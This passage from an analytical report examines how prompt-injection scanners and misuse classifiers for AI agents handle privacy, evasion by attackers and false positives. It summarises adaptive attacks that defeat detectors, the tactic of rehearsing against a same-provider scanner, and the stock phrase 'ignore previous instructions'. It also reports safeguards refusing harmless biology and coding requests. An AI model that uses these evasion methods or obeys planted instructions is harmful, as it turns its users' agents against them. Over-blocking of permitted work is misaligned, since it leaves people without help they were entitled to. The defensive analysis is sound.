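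OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, divides the information in a similar way. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can share the relevant text in an appeal. This partly solves the problem Tetali raises, because the customer decides whether to let someone read the text.

Both systems look for misuse and for agents that exceed their instructions. An injection scanner could send its reports the same way, to the company whose employee received the vendor's email, while the provider would learn only that an attack had occurred.

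The customer still has to trust the provider's software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that a company's systems may still be able to read text that its employees can't. The software has to decrypt the logs to scan them, wherever they are stored. These systems can also create a log that wouldn't exist under the older form of zero retention. The log belongs to the customer, but a thief could steal it or a court might demand it.

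Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer's security team now also has to handle the alerts. A bank can manage that more easily than a small business. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers and spoke to every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. People on consumer plans have equally private mail but lack these customers' bargaining power, and Anthropic keeps their flagged conversations for the longest periods in the table.

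### Publishing what the scanner looks for

A provider could also reduce the need for trust by publishing what its scanner looks for, what happens when it flags something, and what data the provider stores. Such a statement could reasonably start by answering the questions Willing suggests business customers should ask: whether the provider retains logs, metadata and safety signals as well as prompts, whether any person can read the content, and who controls the encryption keys. For an injection scanner, users would also need a dated record of every change to what the scanner looks for.

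Providers already announce some changes of this kind. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* said the company was expanding its misuse safeguards to cover new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. This shows that a provider can extend its safeguards to a new target when it sees a danger, and can tell the public about the change. But announcements cover only the changes that the provider chooses to disclose.

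An outside audit could test the rest without giving attackers a copy of the scanner. Auditors could run it on thousands of harmless emails, including political newsletters, union messages and letters from doctors, and compare how often it flagged each kind. A scanner secretly trained to find union organisers would flag union messages unusually often. If the scanner ran in sealed hardware, attestation could then show that the servers were still using the version the auditors had tested. But auditors find only what they think to test for, so a scanner trained to react to one person's name would probably pass.

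The DeepLearning.AI article, written before either system was generally available, found that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the specific criteria by which it judges activity unsafe. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI began letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI models, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Such an arrangement could also cover privacy, but a review of whether monitoring catches enough misuse does not necessarily examine whether it reads too much.

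### Learning from attacks without keeping the mail

A provider that keeps nothing can't train its scanner on the attacks it has just seen. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* has allowed it to train models for its trust and safety team on flagged conversations. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards rules out such training for the customers who use it. If many businesses adopt such terms, providers will probably have to rely more on consumers' conversations, artificial attacks and examples that customers volunteer.

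When a provider finds a prompt injection in an email, it could cut out the white paragraph, store it without the account's name and delete the rest. The user would lose very little privacy, and the provider could look for the same attack in other inboxes. This compromise works less well for misuse, because the text worth studying is then the user's own rather than a stranger's.

The collection would also include false positives. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a scanner catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless mail. Out of a million emails, it would flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless messages, so fewer than one in a hundred stored passages would come from an attacker, and the rest would come from other people's private mail. A provider could keep out most of this harmless text by storing a passage only after a slower, more accurate check, or after the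 user agrees. Asking the user is better for privacy, though people who have just learned that their agent was under attack may agree too readily.

### One flagged email under three sets of rules

Suppose a scanner correctly flags the vendor's email in December 2026, and the agent ignores the white paragraph and finishes the drafts. The email stays in the mailbox until the user deletes it, whatever the provider does, but the rules determine what else is kept.

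On Anthropic's consumer plans, the text is also part of a stored conversation, which follows the plan's ordinary rules unless Anthropic's systems flag the session as a breach of its usage policy, perhaps because the planted request resembles data theft. In that case, Anthropic may keep the conversation until December 2028 and the score until December 2033. During the five years between those dates, Anthropic could hold the score without the email that would show the user was the victim.

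Now suppose the user works for a bank whose agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and the bank fetches the mail with its own tool. The conversation goes into the bank's cloud storage. Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer, though it may still hold a classifier result. The bank should make sure its contract overrides the general exception for flagged text. If the monitoring software raises an alert, the bank's security staff can open the log, find the white paragraph and warn colleagues who deal with the same vendor. The log also contains the employee's drafts, so the bank can read them.

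Under the third set of rules, the agent and the scanner run in sealed hardware with no log, and the verdict goes only to the agent. The server deletes the email, the score and the drafts once it has returned the answer. The provider keeps no data that it could review or lose, but it can't warn anyone else who received the same message. If the vendor's email had been harmless and the scanner had withheld it by mistake, the user could still find it in the mailbox, but no one could look up why it was withheld.

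## Does scanning stop prompt injection?

A good content scanner catches most of the injections it was built to recognise, but it misses far more when attackers keep revising their text. AI companies report that few attacks succeed against their finished products. Those products combine a scanner with other safeguards, and the published figures don't show how much of the protection comes from the scanner.

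### Detectors under sustained attack

Designers usually test a detector on a fixed collection of known injections, which it can pass by learning to recognise those particular texts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who change their methods in response to the defence. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers out of a model. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the companies that build these safeguards know about the problem.

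Four of the defences were detectors that work separately from the agent's model, as many content scanners do. An automated attacker submitted a text, received the detector's verdict and confidence score, and tried again. It succeeded in more than 90% of cases against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. It succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard, a detector from university researchers.

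Human attackers did at least as well as the automated one. More than 500 people took part in an online competition and produced 123 successful injections against the detectors even in the strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These are worst-case results. An outsider attacking a provider's product doesn't normally see the scanner's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They still consider detectors worth using, since detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but they found that adding more didn't solve the problem.

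They also tested MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the material the model has read leads to the same tool calls. Attacks succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Keeping the defence secret therefore helped, but not nearly enough for a provider to rely on.

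A 90% success rate against a detector doesn't show how many attacks would have succeeded without it. In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues measured success rates with and without a defence. Their attacker was also weaker and more realistic, because it didn't know which defence the agent had. When the GPT-4o-mini agent had no defence, 52.4% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The table shows how well three filters protected it.

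| Filter | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, adaptive attacks | Reduction compared with no filter, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 36% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 71% |

The filters prevented between about a third and 70% of the adaptive attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is useful protection, but much less than PIGuard's perfect score on fixed attacks suggests. PIGuard and ProtectAI owed part of their success to overly broad filtering, which also removed harmless text that the agent needed for the user's work.

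GPT-4o-mini is old and fairly weak, and the rates would be lower for a current model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resists injection better, adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 4.6% of cases. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded in 0.3% of cases even without a filter, so any detector would look excellent in that test.

### Tasks that leave the decision to the text

How well a filter works also depends on what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues sorted their tasks by how much the user left open. A request to change an address to one given in the message leaves nothing open. When the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the agent has to get the amount and recipient from a file. When the user asks it to do everything on a to-do list, whoever wrote the list chooses the actions.

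With PIGuard, adaptive attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified everything and 54.2% when the user had left the action open. The other two filters also did worse on open tasks, where at least 46% of attacks succeeded against each. ProtectAI, the best of the three overall, let through more than eleven times as many attacks on open tasks as on fully specified ones.

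This is probably because these filters look for text that reads like an instruction. If the user has told the agent to do whatever is on a list, an attacker can add an item worded like the others. Filters therefore struggle with open-ended tasks, as containment does.

### A probe that did better

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for a probe, the type of detector that uses a model's internal activity. The probe applies a simple formula to the activations of a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at the last token of the text. Zou, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with planted instructions. Checking a text takes about 0.03 seconds.

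Across eight collections of attacks, PIShield missed an average of 1.4%, PromptGuard 8.7%, PIGuard 70.2% and Protect AI's detector 75.9%. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack in *AutoDojo*, so even in fixed tests, a detector's score depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose.

Zou and colleagues then gave an attacker full access to the probe and the model. The attacker used calculus-based optimisation to search for text that the model would obey and the probe would pass as clean. Among 100 texts sampled from each of four collections, the probe missed 2% in one and none in the other three. The researchers suggest that the attacker's two aims conflict, because text that is better at making the model obey also produces a clearer sign of an instruction in the model's activations. If they are right, probes have an advantage over detectors that look only at wording.

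That last result conflicts less with the findings of Nasr and colleagues than it seems to. The optimisation used against PIShield is a type that Nasr and colleagues call unreliable against language models. They broke the four detectors using human attackers and a search run by a language model, and nobody tried either on PIShield. Most of the texts used to test PIShield also came from collections of questions and passages, not from agents working with tools. Because PIShield looks for the presence of an instruction, it is most likely to miss the attacks that did best in *AutoDojo*, which read like ordinary data.

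PIShield is a good reason to expect more from probes. This is relevant to Anthropic, which describes its own injection scanner as a probe. But PIShield isn't yet evidence that a probe can withstand a persistent attacker.

### What providers report for whole products

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In November 2025 it tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The share of individual attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the extension's first release, and 1.4% with improved ones. For three other Claude models, the share was 12.0% to 13.8% with no safeguards and 1.9% to 2.4% with the improved ones.

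The first safeguards therefore prevented only 5% to 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have fooled the models, while the improved ones prevented 80% to 86%. Better scanning may not explain all of the improvement, because Anthropic changed both the classifiers and the way the software steers the model after they flag an attack. The original classifiers may have recognised many of the same attacks without getting the model to act on the warning.

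Later figures come from Anthropic's system cards. For the February 2026 Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic tested the model against adaptive attackers separately in coding, browsing and computer use (operating software through its graphical interface). VentureBeat reported the results for coding and for a graphical interface, and in a second article reported the browser results from the May 2026 Opus 4.8 card. In all the Opus 4.6 and 4.8 tests in the table, the model could reason before acting.

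| Model and test | How the rate is counted | Attack success, no safeguards | Attack success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Per attack, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | After 1 attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | After 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

Only the comparison across each row is reliable. Opus 4.8 on its own has a much worse browser figure than the older Opus 4.5, but a harder test is a better explanation than weaker resistance to injection, because the Opus 4.8 card also shows that when models took the same test, rates fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview.

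The safeguards seem to work much better in some settings than in others. In the browser, they cut the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 to about a sixtieth of what it was without them. In the graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts still got through 57.1% of the time. The two percentages in that row are what 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14 would give, so the test may have been small and the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Even so, the safeguards clearly haven't solved the problem in that setting.

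In a restricted coding environment, by contrast, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. A scanner could not have improved on that result, though it might still have helped against a better method of attack.

Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. The article describes this as a result for Anthropic's own software, which suggests that the safeguards were on. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

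Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or beats Opus 5 on every injection test it covers. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), simply calls it more resistant. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model got better at resisting instructions in web pages and tool results but worse at resisting those in text that users paste in themselves. A scanner like Perplexity's, which checks only the output of marked tools, would miss pasted text. If the user copied the vendor's email into the chat, the hidden paragraph would arrive as part of the user's own message.

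Anthropic tested prompt injection again for its November 2026 models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that these are the same underlying model with different safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. An attack success rate measured with one product's safeguards on may therefore not hold for another product built on the same model.

Other providers are harder to compare. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported only how well the model resisted known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and outside services, according to VentureBeat. A score on known attacks can't be compared with Anthropic's results against an adaptive attacker, and a provider that publishes results from a harder test will look worse.

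### A stronger attacker

By autumn 2026, attacks that people had devised in Gray Swan's public competitions rarely worked when reused on new models, succeeding less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues asked in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) whether this meant the problem was solved or the attackers had become too weak.

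The Google DeepMind researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a task with several tools and the attacker controls the last tool result. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent call a particular tool unrelated to the task, with almost exactly the right details. In one scenario, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record a set of blood pressure readings. Sixteen AI agents worked together on each attack and shared 320 tries.

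For the Gemini models, the team switched off all protection outside the model, including safety classifiers. The results show how much protection other safeguards still need to provide. Each figure in the table is the share of scenarios in which the attacker failed.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 tries by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Resisted 150 tries by Gemini 4 Argon | Resisted 320 tries by Gemini 4 Argon |
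|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model in the study, but the strongest attacker still succeeded against it in 34 of 100 scenarios. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did as badly as Kimi K3 when that attacker was allowed all 320 tries. Customers who run such a model on their own servers, perhaps to keep their mail away from a provider, have the most to gain from a scanner.

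Gemini 4 Argon, which has a perfect score in the first column, held up completely against three weaker Gemini models used as attackers but failed in 13 scenarios when the attacker was as capable as itself. This is a reason to be cautious about other perfect scores. A test result can go out of date without any change to the product when attackers gain access to better models.

The attacker's goals in the test behind the 34% figure were deliberately harmless, so the model couldn't protect itself by noticing that an action was dangerous. Real attacks on Gemini may therefore succeed at a different rate. A request to forward confidential mail, for example, is easier for both the model and an action classifier to recognize as dangerous. But an attacker can sometimes do damage through several steps that each look harmless.

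Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Google's external defences turned on. Their attacker broke 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%) against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries. This can't be compared with the attacker's 99% success rate against the same model in the main test, because the smaller test used different scenarios, openly malicious goals, a weaker attacker model and far fewer tries. It is therefore unknown how much the defences helped. The researchers conclude that companies need several layers of defence and shouldn't rely only on training the model. That conclusion supports using scanners, but the test doesn't show how well they work.

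### One attempt or a hundred

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the share of scenarios broken would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan found a share close to 38% after ten attempts but far below 99% after 100, so some scenarios must be much easier to break than others. The attacker soon breaks the easy ones, and further attempts on the hard ones achieve little.

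This matters for interpreting Anthropic's 1.4% attack success rate for the Chrome extension, which is an average over individual attacks. The successes could be spread thinly across environments, so that a persistent attacker would eventually break most of them, or concentrated in a few that fail repeatedly. The rate per attack is useful to a user whose agent reads one malicious email, but a company targeted by a determined group needs to know the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeds.

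How many attempts an attacker can realistically make depends on how they get feedback. Someone who emails a stranger's agent may never learn whether the attack worked, and repeated failures might attract attention. But an attacker can open an account with the same provider, practise on an agent with the same scanner, and email the victim only after finding an attack that works.

### What no successes in 129 scenarios can show

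The best published result is the zero for Opus 5 in the browser. It is strong evidence, but 129 scenarios are too few to show that the true rate is zero. If attacks succeed in a share p of such scenarios, and the scenarios are independent, the chance of seeing no success at all is

(1 − p)¹²⁹

If p were 5%, that chance would be only about 0.1%, so the test practically rules out a rate that high. If p were 2.3%, the chance would be 5%, the conventional cutoff for rejecting a value. The result is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to about 2.3%. At 2.3%, if 1,000 users each encountered an attack like those in the test, about 23 agents would be hijacked.

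The scenarios probably aren't fully independent, because the same attacker and methods recur in many of them. If the 129 scenarios carried only as much information as 40 independent ones, the upper limit would rise to 7.2%. The calculation also doesn't cover attackers stronger than the one in the test, as the case of Gemini 4 Argon shows.

A larger test would lower the limit, but a provider would need about 3,000 independent scenarios without a single successful attack to bring it down to 0.1%.

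### When the model and the scanner fail together

Multiplying failure rates is as risky for a model and its scanner as it is for a scanner and an action classifier. Suppose an agent's model obeys 5% of injections, and a scanner that withholds flagged text misses 10%. If the two failures are independent, the share of injections that get through is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 0.5%. If they aren't, the second number has to be the scanner's miss rate for the particular attacks that fool the model. That rate could be anything from zero to 100%:

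| Share of model-fooling attacks that the scanner misses | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% (independent failures) | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

In the last row, the scanner catches 90% of attacks but adds no protection, because the model would have ignored those 90% anyway.

The evidence is mixed on whether scanners catch the texts that fool the model. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, many of the texts that got past the detectors weren't obviously harmful and didn't openly try to override the user. Such texts would tend to fool both the model and the scanner. But Zou and colleagues propose a conflict of aims that, if real, would make a probe best at catching the texts most likely to make the model obey.

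An adaptive attacker makes both layers more likely to fail on the same attack. Even an attacker who sees only whether the whole attack worked will keep just the versions that pass both layers and build on those.

Anthropic's browser figures give a rough idea of the overall effect. If the attacks with and without safeguards were comparable, about 18% of those that worked on Opus 4.5 without safeguards also got past the improved safeguards (1.4 out of every 8.0). For Opus 4.8, the share was under 2%. These are good results, but they cover everything Anthropic counts as a safeguard, which could include action classifiers as well as scanners.

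The multiplication also assumes that a flagged attack always fails, which needn't be true if the agent only gets a warning, as in auto mode. If a tenth of the flagged attacks that would have succeeded without the warning still succeed with it, and failures are independent, that adds 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.45%, and nearly doubles the total to 0.95%. Improving the response to a flag can therefore matter as much as improving the scanner, and a better response may be part of what changed between the two versions of the Chrome extension.

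### A test of the scanner alone

A provider could settle most of this by running the same model on the same tasks in four versions: with no safeguards, with only the content scanner, with only the action classifier, and with both. Comparing the first two would show the scanner's effect on its own. Comparing the last two would show what the scanner adds to a product that already checks the agent's actions, which matters more in deciding whether the provider needs to scan the user's mail.

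The attacker would have to develop new attacks against each version. Reusing attacks developed against the undefended model would make the scanner look more effective than it is, because those attacks weren't designed to get past it. *AutoDojo* already works this way for open filters and is the closest published precedent for such a test. Providers would need to add their own scanners, current models, and attackers as strong as the one Kurakin and colleagues used. They would also need to report results for both one attempt and many, and count the tasks each version completed, because a scanner that withheld every email would stop every injection.

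Classifiers for other dangers can also affect the results, as the hacking classifier did by rerouting Claude Fable 5.1's work to an older model. The provider would have to keep these classifiers the same in all four versions or test them too.

The test would also have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, reliably showing that a scanner cuts the attack success rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 independent attacks with the scanner and as many without it. Providers can evidently run a test this large. Anthropic made between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts on each configuration of the Chrome extension in 2025, although repeated attempts on the same page provide less evidence than independent ones.

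Outsiders generally can't test a provider's scanner themselves, because they can't switch it on and off separately from the provider's other safeguards. The provider would have to publish the results or give independent researchers access, as OpenAI has begun to do for evaluations of its safeguards. It would help even to publish just the scanner's detection rate on attacks that fool the model when it has no protection.

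## How often scanners flag harmless text, and what follows

When a scanner flags something an agent has read, the flag is probably wrong, even if the scanner rarely makes mistakes. Planted instructions are so rare that a tiny error rate on ordinary text produces more false flags than there are attacks. The harm from false flags depends mainly on how the provider responds, which can range from warning the agent to reporting to the police.

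### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a provider scans a million emails and web pages, and 100 of them contain attacks. The scanner catches 90% of the attacks, as in the earlier example of storing attacks, but flags 0.1% of harmless items instead of 1%. It therefore flags 90 attacks and about 1,000 harmless items, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

More generally, let π be the share of items that contain attacks, s the share of attacks that the scanner catches, and f the share of harmless items that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

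πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Catching every attack would hardly raise the share of flags that are correct, because it would add only ten true flags. To make half the flags correct, the provider would have to cut f, the share of harmless items it flags, to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

An individual user sees far fewer errors. If a scanner flags 0.1% of harmless items, an agent that reads 200 such items has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of at least one false flag. At a rate of 1%, the chance is 87%. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. Someone whose work is full of text that resembles attacks may see false flags every day, while most people see almost none.

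The share of flags that are correct also depends on whom attackers target. If one in 100 emails to a company's finance director contained an attack, about 90% of the same scanner's flags on that inbox would be correct.

### How rare attacks are

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the matches, partly by hand, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. A phrase search misses attacks in unusual wording, so the true number is higher.

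Many of the confirmed injections had aims other than theft. Some website owners wanted to stop AI systems from using their content or to find out which visitors were bots. The most common template told the model to return random numbers. A flag on such a page is technically correct but doesn't protect the user from much. Khodayari and colleagues found that the 13 models they tested followed such instructions at most 8% of the time.

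Their search also shows the base-rate problem in real data. It produced only about nine false matches per million pages, yet of the 20,350 pages that matched the phrases, more than half (10,674) contained no confirmed injection. Many of these harmless pages were tutorials, documentation or news articles about prompt injection.

Google had the same problem with a scan it described in April 2026, reporting an "overwhelming number of false positive detections". Many came from research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. According to SecurityWeek, Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to filter them out. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the scan covered two to three billion pages a month and that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Even if attacks doubled from eight per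 million pages, they would still be far too rare for most flags to be correct.

Neither count covers private email. Attackers choose whom to email, and a crawler can't see the messages. Providers that scan mail for their agents can best measure how often it contains injections.

### Measured errors on web pages

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold of BrowseSafe, Perplexity's scanner, to flag 1% of harmless pages. Their published results imply a rate closer to 2% in the final test. About half the test pages contained attacks, so the false positive rate follows from the share of attacks caught, s, and the share of flags that were correct, P:

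f ≈ s(1 − P) / P

For BrowseSafe, this is 0.841 × 0.022 / 0.978, or about 1.9%. The table shows the same calculation for other detectors on the same test.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 22% | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 59% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79% | 6% |
| BrowseSafe | 84% | 2% |
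| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extended reasoning | 87% | 27% |

Haiku caught slightly more attacks than BrowseSafe but flagged about 14 times as many harmless pages. In the test, 98% of BrowseSafe's flags were correct. If only one page in 10,000 contained an attack, about 0.4% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. So when a provider advertises the share of correct flags from a test like this, the figure reflects the mix of pages in the test as much as the scanner.

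Across more than 20 models, average accuracy fell from 90% on pages with no harmless decoys to 81% on pages with three, so a scanner may do better on a plain email than on the test pages.

False flags can also stop an agent from finishing its work. The study that broke four published detectors with adaptive attacks also measured how many of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks an agent could complete when nobody was attacking it. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 72 tasks without a detector, 70 with PromptGuard, 57 with Google's Model Armor, and 38 with either PIGuard or Protect AI's detector. PromptGuard, which interfered least with ordinary work, stopped few of the adaptive attacks.

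These results don't show how Anthropic's own injection scanner performs. Anthropic's accounts of auto mode give error rates for the action classifier but not for the scanner.

### What the action classifier's figures add

Auto mode's action classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions taken from the work of Anthropic employees, whose habits may differ from those of other users. It missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions, or 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

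Even at a rate of 0.4%, an agent that took 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors were independent. Anthropic argues that this is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrongful block. If each wrongful block ended the session, the same classifier would make long tasks impractical.

Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found that about 10% of its sessions included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, so by itself it supports neither claim.

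*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found many more errors on harder cases. It tested auto mode on 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not the permitted scope, such as a request to clean up branches of a code project. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions (19.8%) and let through 115 of 142 unacceptable ones (81%). Some of the misses were file edits that auto mode doesn't send to the classifier.

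The evaluators deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and another Claude model did the first round of grading, which people then checked. The results therefore don't contradict Anthropic's 0.4% figure for everyday work. But they suggest that an average over routine actions is a poor guide to the cases in which a user most needs good judgement. The same may be true of content scanners, because a newsletter is easier to classify correctly than an email listing a manager's urgent orders.

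### A provider that chose more false flags

Anthropic's misuse classifiers for Claude Fable 5 show what happens when a provider deliberately accepts many false positives. Their error rates don't carry over to an injection scanner, which looks for something else, but in both cases the provider must choose how readily to flag text, and Anthropic has explained its choice in detail.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls the extra blocked zone a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, because a user who gets just past the classifier's boundary reaches only material that is unlikely to be dangerous.

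Soon after the model's release in June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune (2026) at the launch that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first.

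*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, gave Fable 5 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 from high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They also blocked 8 of the 15 questions in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

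*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the blocks also lowered Fable 5's scores in independent tests. The model refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long professional tasks. On a set of graduate-level science questions run by the testing company Vals AI, its score fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures. The same change lowered its overall score on the company's main index only from 75.1% to 74.9%, so a product can have a low average error rate and still be nearly useless for one profession.

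In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology requests to block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 handed to a less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests. If so, the original error rate was avoidable, because a better classifier can flag fewer harmless requests without missing many more harmful ones.

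Anthropic also cut interventions by its cybersecurity safeguards about 60% per Claude Code session for Fable 5.1, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic now allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, rather than from more accurate classifiers. Anthropic doesn't state the starting level for either percentage, so readers can't calculate what share of harmless requests the classifiers still block.

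An injection scanner doesn't need as wide a safety margin as the one for biology. Anthropic fears that a missed biology request could help someone build a weapon, whereas a missed injection usually harms one user or company. That harm can be severe, but it doesn't justify flagging as much harmless text if each flag takes something away from the user.

### Who bears the errors

Injection scanners probably inconvenience security researchers most. Most of what these researchers read is the kind of report or example that Google and Khodayari and colleagues had to filter out. A scanner that withholds flagged pages would remove the material a researcher had asked an agent to summarise.

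Misuse classifiers also flag harmless requests. Anthropic doesn't intend to block log analysis, incident response or the study of existing malware on Fable 5, but accepts that its safety margin will block some harmless requests of these kinds. It also blocks "a large fraction" of requests that it considers low-risk, such as scans of publicly accessible systems.

Doctors and patients had the same problem with biology questions. Users reported that harmless requests set off Fable 5's safeguards and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic loosened the safeguards in August, expecting the change to help people who ask about symptoms or lab results and to let Fable 5 give clinicians more support. Fable 5.2, the latest version, still hands many questions about virology, toxicology and drug design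 to an older model.

Scanning can affect users who never ask about a sensitive subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the misuse checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, web results and material from connected services. A doctor who asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests could therefore set off a biology classifier if one of the emails has a virology paper attached.

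In Anthropic's own apps, the older model that takes over handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same classifier again, because the original text is still in the conversation. The user may also pay for a request that was blocked by mistake, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered. It does so in the categories where it says its false positive rates are lowest.

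A lawyer preparing a fraud case may ask an agent to read hundreds of deceptive emails, all full of urgent instructions. If a scanner withholds some of them, the agent's summary of the evidence could have gaps. If the provider also stores what the scanner flags, a false alarm can put a client's confidential documents in a record that neither the client nor the lawyer chose to create.

Anthropic offers vetted security and life-science professionals looser misuse safeguards through access programmes. Students, patients and independent researchers may lack the credentials to qualify, and applicants must tell the provider more about themselves. An injection scanner could more simply let a user confirm that they want the agent to read a particular page as material to study, while other limits still prevent the agent from following instructions on the page.

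### A blocked page and a police report

How certain a provider should be before it acts depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a mistaken response costs c and a missed attack costs m, it is worth responding when the probability of an attack exceeds

c / (c + m)

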